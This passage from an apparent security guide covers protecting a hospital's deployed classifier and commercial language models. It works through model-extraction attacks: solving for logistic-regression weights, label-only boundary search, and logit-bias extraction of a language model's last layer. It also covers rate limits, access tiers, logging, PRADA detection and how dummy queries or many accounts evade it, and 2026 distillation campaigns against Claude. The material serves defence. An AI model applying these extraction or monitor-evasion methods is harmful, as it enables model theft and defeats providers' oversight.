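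A checker who repeats training steps must also accept small differences in the results, because rounding can make two GPUs give slightly different answers to the same calculation, as in the case of quantised models. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built such a tolerance into *Proof-of-Learning*. The trainer keeps a log with regular copies of the weights and a list of the data used in between. A checker repeats selected stretches and accepts the log if the resulting weights are close enough to the logged ones.

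The original proof-of-learning paper argued that faking a training log would take at least as much work as training the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) described ways to fake one with less work. In 2023, several of the original researchers published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. A log is still useful for finding honest mistakes, but a hospital shouldn't rely on it to catch a determined cheat.

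Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem of tolerance, because the company proves an exact calculation. VeriML used them for its sampled steps, with simple methods such as linear regression and small neural networks. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters and 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second.

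Proving a single answer is more practical. *zkLLM* (2024) could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, which might be acceptable for an occasional audit but not for every query.

Such proofs can also fail. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard way of producing proofs without exchanging messages. By choosing the program carefully, they could produce a proof of a false result that still passed verification. This is a good reason for the hospital to choose the program itself, though it doesn't mean that all zero-knowledge proofs are unsafe.

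| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating all the work | About as much as the original training | Rounding differences between machines |
| Repeating a sample | Depends on the size of the sample | Can easily miss one bad step |
| Training log | Storage for many copies of the model, plus repeated stretches | Researchers have forged logs cheaply |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Very high for the party doing the work, low for the checker | Too slow for training large models, and flaws in the proof system |
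| Attestation | Usually a few per cent | Physical attacks on the hardware |

A hospital in a federated project can't let anyone repeat its training, because that would mean sharing its images. The remaining ways to check its updates are attestation and zero-knowledge proofs.

### A language model trained with strangers' computers

In May 2025, the American company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters. People around the world had contributed computing power to its training, and the company did not need to know or trust them.

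Prime Intellect made the problem easier by dividing the work. It started with an existing model, QwQ-32B, and improved it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. The strangers' computers only ran the model on mathematics and programming problems. Computers the company trusted then used the answers to update the weights, so no stranger could send a false update directly.

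A stranger could still cheat by using a smaller model or making up answers. To prevent this, a method called TOPLOC had each computer send a short fingerprint of the model's intermediate results with its answers. A checking computer ran the correct model on the finished text and compared the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is much faster than generating the text, because a model has to generate tokens one at a time but can process finished text all at once.

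Other checks targeted cheating that leaves the fingerprint intact. The system chose which problems each computer had to attempt, so nobody could pick only the easy ones. It also checked whether an answer had ended naturally, since a computer could save time by cutting answers short.

The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, and the run is not evidence that strangers can safely compute the weight updates. But it suggests that when a project can't keep all the work with trusted parties, it helps to give strangers the tasks whose results are easy to check.

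### Is the host running the right model?

A hospital faces a similar problem if it tests a public language model for drafting X-ray reports and then pays another company to host it. The host could save money by running a quantised version or a smaller model instead, and the hospital's test results would no longer apply.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a way to check whether a host is serving the genuine model. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a genuine copy, then uses a statistical test to see whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. This is stricter than the earlier test of a model's origin, which a quantised copy should pass. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed significantly from those of the original weights.

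The difference may come from fraud, or the host may have openly quantised the model or used other settings. The hospital would want to know either way. It needs a genuine copy for comparison, which it can rent for a few hours if the model is public. If only the developer can run the model, the best the hospital can do is save answers while it trusts the service and compare later answers with them.

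Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting small changes such as quantisation, or a host that swaps the model for only some queries. A host that recognises the test prompts could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The hospital should therefore draw its test prompts from its ordinary work, with patients' details removed, and spread them over several weeks.

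## Restricting what users can obtain from a deployed model

A doctor who sends an X-ray to the hospital's classifier never sees the model's weights, but every answer she gets depends on them, so an attacker with the same kind of account can learn about the model by choosing what to send. Under the first half of SEC.RQ.12, the model should be as isolated as possible from its clients (the users and their programs). Marchal and colleagues explain that users should get only the access that the system needs to do its job. The hospital has to work out how much detail a doctor needs in each answer and how many answers she needs a day.

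### What each kind of answer reveals

| What the user receives | Evasion | Model extraction | Training-data inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "pneumonia" | The attacker sees only whether the answer has flipped | Has to search for the points where the label changes | Has little evidence to work with |
| A probability | Sees whether each small change to the image helps | Gets an equation from each query | Can look for unusually high confidence |
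| A score for every possible diagnosis | Also sees which wrong answer is closest | Gets several equations from each query | Can compare the whole pattern of scores |
| The weights | Can calculate the best change without any queries | Already has the model | Can use the strongest methods, some of which reconstruct training examples |

Suppose an attacker brightens a few pixels of an X-ray and the classifier's reported probability of pneumonia falls from 0.91 to 0.90. He knows the change helped and can build on it. If the classifier returned only labels, he would have seen "pneumonia" both times and learned almost nothing.

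For a classifier with two possible answers, the probability of one answer is as informative as the full list of scores, because the two scores add up to 1. If the hospital uses a model that distinguishes ten lung diseases, the full list gives users more information than a single probability.

### Recovering a model from three answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it can take to copy a model that returns probabilities. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

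```
p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b))
```

This equation isn't linear, but the attacker can undo the conversion by taking the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

```
ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b
```

A model might estimate the risk of pneumonia from temperature (x1) and breathing rate (x2), each scaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is very high. An attacker who doesn't know the model's weights (w1 and w2) or bias (b) sends three queries to work them out.

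| Query (x1, x2) | Probability returned | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | b = −2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | w1 + b = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.7311 | 1 | w2 + b = 1 |

The first equation gives b = −2, and the other two then give w1 = 1 and w2 = 3. The user now has the whole model and can compute its output for any other query. Any three queries that don't lie on one line would work.

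Copying a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, one for each unknown. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for their test models and 113 at most. The number doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to train can take as few queries to copy as any other model of its size.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations cannot be solved directly, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the model's answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknown weights, 2,225 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%.

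*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out that the attacker has to know the model's architecture to write down the equations. But hiding the architecture gives a simple model little protection, because the attacker can record one set of the model's answers, try several likely architectures on his own computer and keep the one that fits.

Copying a model can also reduce the total number of queries an attacker needs for other attacks. For a model that recognises the faces of 40 people, an earlier method of reconstructing faces from the model's outputs took about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the service again.

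### Why returning only labels doesn't end the attack

If the pneumonia model returns only "yes" for probabilities above 50% and "no" for those below, the attacker can no longer set up the three equations. But the attacker can still look for inputs where the answer changes.

He keeps the temperature at 0, and the model outputs "no" for a breathing rate of 0 and "yes" for 1. He then tries 0.5 ("no") and 0.75 ("yes"), and keeps halving the interval. After ten halvings he knows that the output changes at about 0.667, to within 0.001. He repeats the search with the temperature at 1, where the output changes at about 0.333. The two points define a line, and the model outputs "yes" on one side and "no" on the other.

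This takes 24 queries instead of three. He still can't tell how confident the model is, because the weights 1, 3 and −2 produce the same labels as 2, 6 and −4. The labels are probably enough for someone who wants free diagnoses or a model on which to practise evasion.

In the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, a search of this kind took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. Another method trains a substitute, then queries the original on the inputs where the substitute is least certain. It needed only 827 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. Copying small neural networks with about 99% agreement took 108,200 queries on average, which would cost about $54 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

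Rounding the probabilities is a milder restriction. If the pneumonia model rounds to two decimal places, the attacker gets 0.12, 0.27 and 0.73, and calculates weights of 1.00 and 2.99 and a constant of −1.99. With one decimal place, he calculates 1.35, 3.04 and −2.20, a noticeably worse copy. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models, where rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference, and rounding to two or three weakened the attack but still left it far more effective than an attack on labels alone.

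Rounding works better for decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches an endpoint with its own label and confidence. A confidence of 0.83172 can identify the endpoint, so an attacker can change one feature of the input at a time and watch for a new confidence. With fewer decimal places, several endpoints share the same confidence. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimal places was enough to seriously weaken the attack.

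Some services also answered queries with missing inputs, which let the attacker uncover a decision tree layer by layer. For one tree trained on tax data, this cut the attack from 101,057 queries to 29,609. The hospital can reject incomplete queries, since an honest doctor has no reason to send only part of an X-ray.

### Stealing the last layer of a language model

A large language model has far too many weights for anyone to recover them all this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) still recovered one layer exactly, except for an ambiguity that no attacker can resolve.

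Just before it chooses the next token, a language model holds a list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A model may have a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000, so its 100,000 scores contain much less independent information than 100,000 unrelated numbers would.

A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens might give these scores:

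| Prompt | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every further row would also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the width is two. A standard calculation on the same rows then gives him the weights of the last layer, though not in their original form, because a model with its internal numbers mixed differently and its last layer adjusted to compensate would produce exactly the same scores.

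OpenAI's query interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. To recover the other scores, the researchers gave four tokens a bonus large enough to push them into the top five, alongside the model's first choice. They used the probabilities to calculate the difference between each token's score and the first choice's, subtracted the bonus, and repeated the process with the next four tokens.

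| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada (width 1,024) | $1 | $4 |
| babbage (width 2,048) | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | about $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | about $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the widths were correct. At its request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the weights they had extracted. Before publication, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

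A provider could forbid using the bonus and the probabilities in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can raise a token's bonus until the model chooses that token, then infer the score from the size of the bonus. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in the loss of one layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack beyond it.

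### Extraction since 2024

Nobody seems to have found a way to extract the next layer since then. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle. In his toy model, an attacker could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the layer below without affecting any output, so no number of queries would reveal their true values. This is a short preprint about a very small model, and the result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a thief does not need weights that never affect the output.

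Most attackers will want a model that does the same job as the deployed one, and they can train it without knowing any of the original weights. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack that used answers from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to train a much smaller model to do a single task.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, measured how much of a model's skill can be copied from different kinds of output. They trained a language model with 600 million parameters on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this improvement to a copy of the model from before that training. The copy gained 12% of the improvement from the scores of only the most likely tokens, 56% from the scores of all tokens, and 96% from the trained model's written solutions.

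Text probably works best for copying a model's abilities because it shows every step of the solution, and providers can't withhold it because it is the product. The experiment made copying easier than usual, since the thief started with the same base model as the owner. Still, it is good evidence that hiding scores protects the last layer far better than it protects the model's abilities.

### Rate limits and identity checks

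A rate limit caps the number of queries in a given time. If a doctor at the hospital reads at most 100 X-rays a day, a limit of 200 would hardly ever affect her. At that limit, an attacker who needs 108,200 queries would take about a year and a half, while one who needs 41 could finish within a day. Rate limits therefore do little to protect very simple models.

Per-account query limits also fail if the attacker can open more accounts. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries. At 10,000 queries a day per account, that would take eleven years with one account but four days with a thousand. The provider could count queries across all accounts instead, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this would require a shared record of every user's queries, which is a serious privacy risk.

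The limit on what users can obtain has to apply to each person. Authentication, such as a password or a hardware key, shows that the same account holder has come back, and an identity check shows who that person is. A hospital already checked its doctors' identities when it hired them, so its main task is to get rid of shared logins. If a whole ward uses one account, the limit has to be high enough for everyone, and a single attacker can use all of it.

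A public service has to verify strangers' identities, perhaps through a payment card or company documents. This makes opening a thousand accounts expensive, but an attacker can still steal a verified user's account or pay other people to register.

Unlike most public services, the hospital could have its X-ray machines sign each image and have the classifier accept only images with a valid signature. An attacker with a doctor's login could then send real X-rays but not the artificial ones he needs for evasion or a precise search. He could still train a substitute model on the classifier's answers to real X-rays. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that such queries look plausible one at a time, so the hospital would need monitoring to detect them.

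### Access tiers

Users have different needs, so the hospital doesn't have to give everyone the same answers.

| User | What the classifier returns | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | Probability, rounded to the nearest 5% | 200 images a day |
| Partner clinic | "Likely", "unclear" or "unlikely" | 100 images a day |
| Approved outside researcher | Exact probability | 5,000 images per project, under contract |
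| Anyone else | Nothing | None allowed |

To test the tiers, the tester logs in as a clinic, which may submit 100 images and receive only rounded probabilities. The server must answer the first 100 images, but refuse a 101st image and any request for the exact probability. The server must round each probability before sending it, because a clinic could read an exact value that its own software only hides on the screen.

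OpenAI gave tiered access to GPT-6 Astra, a model it considered dangerous in the hands of skilled attackers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that the company had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered safety protocols. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations would get it first. The public version, which followed, refuses advanced hacking requests. In November, OpenAI released a separate version for people who look for security flaws, which Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as built to keep their research "in scope".

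These tiers restrict what the model will help with, to protect other people's computers, whereas the hospital's SEC.RQ.12 mainly protects the model and its training data. Both depend on a barrier around the model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports on tests the institute ran with the cyber safeguards switched off, and warns that the results don't reflect the public version. The dangerous abilities are still in the model, so anyone who gets into a privileged account can use them. The highest tier should therefore have the fewest people and the strictest login.

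### Models on users' devices and models anyone can download

If each clinic runs the classifier on its own machine, the clinic also controls the restrictions on its use. It can reset the query counter, read the exact probability from memory, and submit as many images as the machine can process. At 20 images a second, that is about 1.7 million a day.

Even if a trusted execution environment hides the weights, an attacker at the clinic can still query the model and physically attack the machine. The hospital should assume that a determined clinic can obtain any model it runs locally, and keep any information that must stay confidential out of the model.

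None of the controls above apply to someone running openly released weights on their own computer, and that person can also retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Deleting the download page doesn't remove existing copies, so a publisher that later finds the model reveals patients' data can only ask people to stop using it. The publisher therefore has to decide on access before the release. One cautious approach is to offer the model through a query interface for several months first.

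Open weights benefit a hospital because it can keep its X-rays in the building and check the model as often as it likes. SEC.RQ.12 makes little sense for open-weights models in general, but it still applies to the hospital's own version if the hospital has retrained it on patients' images.

### What the restrictions cost

A doctor with forty X-rays waiting wants to read the most urgent first. If the classifier returns only the label "pneumonia", she can't tell a patient with a predicted probability of 51% from one with 99%. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 5% keeps most of the useful information, so it suits her better than returning labels alone. A strict rate limit could also cut her off during an epidemic, so when hospital staff exceed the limit, the system should alert the security team and keep answering.

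Programmers also lose useful functions when access is restricted. The token bonus that made the 2024 attack possible lets them keep a language model to a fixed format or steer its style without retraining it. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bonus with a list of forbidden tokens, which would block their attack but preserve only some of these uses.

These restrictions can prevent outside researchers from checking a model independently. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures how much training text a language model can be made to reveal, but its method assumes that the auditor can see token probabilities and control how the model selects tokens. A provider that withholds both from everyone makes it harder for attackers to extract private text and for anyone else to discover that the model leaks it. Carlini and colleagues could test only models for which they had advance permission.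 A research tier solves part of this problem, but the provider then chooses who may examine its model.

Explanations are the hardest case, because their purpose is to reveal how the model works. A common kind gives the rate at which the probability rises with each input. For logistic regression, this rate is *p*(1 − *p*) times the input's weight. In the pneumonia example, the query (0, 0) returns a probability of 0.1192, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.105, and the explanation is 0.105 for temperature and 0.315 for breathing rate. The attacker divides both numbers by 0.105 to get the weights, 1 and 3. He gets the constant from the probability, as before, so he copies the whole model with one query instead of three. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2019 result that such explanations are also enough to copy a simple neural network almost exactly.

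For an X-ray, the explanation is usually a heat map of which parts of the image affected the answer. A map of every pixel in a 512 × 512 image contains 262,144 numbers, while a map that uses a 16 × 16 grid contains 256. The hospital could show doctors the coarse map and keep the detailed one for approved researchers. It shouldn't drop the maps altogether, since even a coarse one can show a doctor that the classifier is reacting to the letter "L" in the corner instead of the patient's lungs.

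## Monitoring the use of a deployed model

An attacker who follows every access rule can still copy the classifier, so the second half of SEC.RQ.12 requires the operator to monitor every interaction with the model for signs of abuse.

Abuse of a deployed model includes using it to harm others as well as attacking the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and model copying. In one case, criminals used a stolen API key for an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on such an account finds only its honest owner, so comparing the account's activity with its usual pattern is more likely to expose the thief.

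### What a log entry contains

The inference server should write a log entry for every query, including those it refuses. For the X-ray classifier, an entry might look like this:

```
account    doctor 0417, workstation 12
time       14 October, 09:31:07
model      chest X-ray classifier, version 4
input      hash of the X-ray
output     85%
action     answered
```

If the hospital later discovers a backdoor in version 4, it can use the model field to find every patient that version assessed. The last field shows whether the server answered, refused or raised an alarm. Recording refusals can help the hospital detect misuse, since an honest doctor has little reason to ask for exact probabilities fifty times.

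The log entry doesn't need a copy of the X-ray, because the hospital's image archive already has one and the hash identifies it. If an image that a doctor submits matches nothing in the archive, it probably didn't come from one of the hospital's patients, and the server should keep a copy for the security team.

The output should be the rounded probability that the doctor saw. Exact probabilities, together with the X-rays, would be ideal for training a copy of the model, so anyone who stole both would not need to send any queries.

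The inference server should send each log entry to a separate machine that lets entries be added but not changed or deleted, so that an intruder can't delete the records, as one did in October's attack on LiteLLM. To test the log, the tester submits one image more than a clinic's limit allows and checks that the refusal appears in the log. The tester then tries to delete that entry with the inference server's credentials. This attempt must fail.

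The proposed controls in NIST's January draft include event logging, log review and automated real-time analysis. Logging alone will give a hospital good evidence after an attack, but it won't stop one.

### How long to keep the log and who may read it

The hospital might set these rules:

| Part of the log | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, with hashes but no images | One year | Security team |
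| Copies of images missing from the archive | 90 days | Two members of the security team together |
| Daily number of queries per account | Three years | Security team |

An extraction attack that stays within the doctors' daily limit can take a year and a half, so a one-year log would contain at most about two thirds of it. The daily totals would cover the whole attack, and they take almost no space and contain nothing about patients.

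The log also records how many X-rays each doctor reads and how fast. If managers can use it to compare doctors, doctors have a reason to go back to sharing accounts, which would make the log useless for security. The hospital should therefore forbid such comparisons in writing and record every search of the log.

### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) is an early method for detecting model extraction from a series of queries. One of its authors, Samuel Marchal, later led the SPATIAL analysis. The method doesn't judge whether any one query is suspicious. It looks at how each account's queries relate to each other:

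1. When an image arrives, the server measures how much it differs from the account's earlier images that got the same answer, and records the smallest difference. (To save memory, it compares the image with only a selection of them.)
2. Once it has more than 100 of these distances, it discards the extreme ones.
3. It calculates how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as a score between 0 and 1.
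4. If the score falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

X-rays of different patients might give distances that vary naturally, such as 38, 45, 41, 52 and 47. An attacker who changes one X-ray in small, equal steps repeatedly gets a distance of 6, which creates a spike that doesn't fit the curve.

Juuti and colleagues tested *PRADA* on models that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table shows how many queries each of three attacks made before *PRADA* raised an alarm. The first attack searches for points where the model's answer changes, the second trains a substitute model, and the third is the researchers' improved version of the second.

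| Model and threshold | Search | Substitute | Improved substitute | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | 0.0% |
| Signs, 0.87 | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 0.0% |
| Signs, 0.90 | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 0.6% |
| Signs, 0.94 | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 0.1%, leaving out one group of honest users |

By the time the alarm was raised, after 130 queries, the attacker could already train a copy of the model on the first 100, which were ordinary images of digits. The researchers estimated that this copy would score 83% for agreement with the original, compared with 98% after the full attack of 102,400 queries. The alarm was more useful for traffic signs, where the copy scored only 32% when the alarm was raised.

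The last row leaves out one group of honest users, simulated cars that photographed the same sign 30 times while driving towards it. Their pictures were so similar that the strictest threshold produced many false alarms. A hospital would have the same problem with patients who have several X-rays in one week.

The false alarm rates also understate how often an honest user would be flagged, because they are calculated per block of 50 queries rather than per account. An account with 6,000 queries has 120 blocks. At 0.6% per block, its honest user has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the blocks are independent.

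An attacker who knows how *PRADA* works can add dummy queries that make the distances look natural. Juuti and colleagues estimate that this takes at least three to ten times as many dummy queries as real ones, for example 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 real queries. They also acknowledge that an attacker can avoid detection by spreading the queries over enough accounts. Later attacks such as KnockoffNets violated its main assumption by sending ordinary images from other datasets, and *D-ADD* (2025) found that *PRADA* could not reliably distinguish these from honest queries.

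### Unauthorised distillation in 2026

The main way to copy a large language model is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Google and Anthropic forbid others to distil their models without permission.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign to make the Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using its Claude models in this way.

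Later figures were larger. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reports on a letter Anthropic sent to US senators in June. Anthropic published more figures in September, which appear in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

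| Disclosed | Target | Company accused | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Gemini | None named | Over 100,000 | Not given |
| February | Claude | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February | Claude | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (see above) |
| February | Claude | MiniMax | Over 13 million | (see above) |
| June | Claude | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 |
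| September | Claude | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Claude | Moonshot AI, May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

The two rows for Alibaba overlap in time, so adding them together would count some queries twice.

Anthropic found most of its evidence in the links between accounts. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Variations on a single prompt, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

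In response, Anthropic built detectors for coordinated accounts and for prompts that try to extract Claude's reasoning. It tightened identity checks and shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Google says it also uses defences that make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse.

OpenAI's models were also targets, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. It accuses six companies of distillation and says that one of them, Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. It advises providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

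### How much of this can outsiders check?

The query counts come only from the providers, but they are probably the most reliable part of the claims, since a provider can read them from its own logs. It is harder to establish who was behind the accounts. Anthropic says that industry partners confirmed some of its conclusions, but it doesn't name the partners. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Internazionale's source, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has rejected the claims.

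Three government agencies back the accusations in the advisory, but they are careless about dates. They list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 can't have contributed to the original R1. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

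### Why a limit per account fails

Anthropic's June figures for Alibaba work out to about 1,160 queries per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A hospital doctor might send more than that in a morning. Moonshot's accounts averaged about 46 a day between May and July. Some accounts probably sent far more than the average, but a limit of 200 queries a day per account would have had little effect on a campaign that spread its queries evenly.

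Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million queries a day came from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 queries per account. The same limit would have forced the operators to use about 15,000 accounts for that volume. That is inconvenient but clearly possible, since Anthropic found one proxy service, a business that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

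These services also mix distillation queries with those of unrelated customers, so the history of any one account looks varied. According to Free Press Journal, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the answers as its own. The requests came from real people, so a detector that looks for artificial queries would not have flagged them.

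A provider can instead apply limits to groups of accounts that share a payment card, a network address, a pattern of query timing or a style of prompt. A hundred accounts that each send 26 queries a day would then count as one customer sending 2,600. Linked accounts may be legitimate, since all the doctors in a hospital may share its network address and payment card. The provider therefore needs a way to recognise legitimate groups, such as a contract that states how many people will use the service.

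A company can also divide its queries among several providers, so that no provider sees much of the campaign. For this reason, the US agencies want AI companies and cloud platforms to compare their records. However, Tom's Hardware reports that some buyers get their training data from logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. Even perfect cooperation would miss these buyers, because the provider sees only the original users, who have done nothing unusual.

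### A hundred hostile accounts among a million

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. If 100 of a service's million accounts are hostile, a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts will flag 99 hostile accounts and 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is hostile.

The detector is still useful because it reduces the search from a million accounts to about ten thousand, and a second check can reduce it further. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first but relies on different evidence, and that human reviewers judge 95% of the remaining accounts correctly.

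| After this step | Hostile accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Independent second check | 98 | 100 | About half |
| Review by people | 93 | 5 | 95% |

The order of the checks matters because human review is slow. At 20 minutes per account, one person would need 3,366 hours, or about two years of work, to review every account the detector flagged, but 66 hours to review the 198 left after the second check.

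The second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the detector flags heavy users and the second check also counts queries, an honest company that sends thousands of queries a day will fail both. If the second check clears only half of the honest accounts, about 5,000 remain, and reviewers still have 1,700 hours of work. A detector based on the wording of prompts would work better with a check of payment details.

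Reviewers can also use links between accounts. Once they confirm that one account is hostile, they may find the others through its payment card, including the one the detector missed.

Repeating the test creates more false alarms. If the detector runs once a month and flags a random 1% of honest accounts each time, it will have flagged about 11% of them, or more than 110,000, by the end of the year. The hospital has an easier task because it has fewer users. With 300 accounts and a weekly check, it would get about three false alarms a week, and the security team could phone the doctors concerned.

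### What to do with a flagged account

The operator can ask the user to confirm their identity, slow the account down, give less detailed answers, or close the account. Because there are so many false alarms, the first response should be one that an honest user can easily resolve.

Secretly changing the answers is more controversial. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely answer to a suspected thief, which would spoil the copy the suspect is training. The US agencies similarly recommend subtle changes to the responses. An operator who did this to every account the detector above flagged would give worse answers to 9,999 honest users without telling them.

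The method may not stop a thief either. Some defences change the probabilities but not the most likely answer, and *D-ADD* notes that a thief can get around these by keeping only that answer. The agencies themselves report that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they receive in order to detect such countermeasures. A deliberately wrong answer about a real X-ray could harm a patient, so a hospital's classifier should never give one, even to an account under suspicion.

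### The cost in privacy

To monitor its users, an operator has to keep or examine what they send. Marchal and colleagues warn that the operator of a central server could read and leak sensitive queries without anyone noticing. Logging keeps those queries for longer and gives more people a reason to look at them.

Monitored traffic can also contain information about people who don't know that the service exists. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers didn't know that their messages were going to Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal, the messages included working login details for a Russian government database and a question, from a user whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese military, about a person whom hundreds of cameras had tracked in Chengdu. Anthropic is right to blame the companies that forwarded the messages, but it could describe the messages only because a person or program had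 examined them.

Some customers sign a zero-retention contract, under which the provider deletes each query and answer as soon as it has replied. A law firm or a hospital may need this to meet its duty of confidentiality. However, a method like *PRADA* then can't detect model theft by comparing new queries with earlier ones. This would also make the contract attractive to a thief, so the provider should offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked.

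The provider can still keep payment details and the number and timing of queries, which were among the signals that exposed the campaigns against Claude. It can also run a detector on each query before deleting it and store only the result, for example that the prompt closely resembled 4,000 others that day. The contract should state which of these records the provider keeps, because "zero retention" suggests to most people that it keeps nothing.

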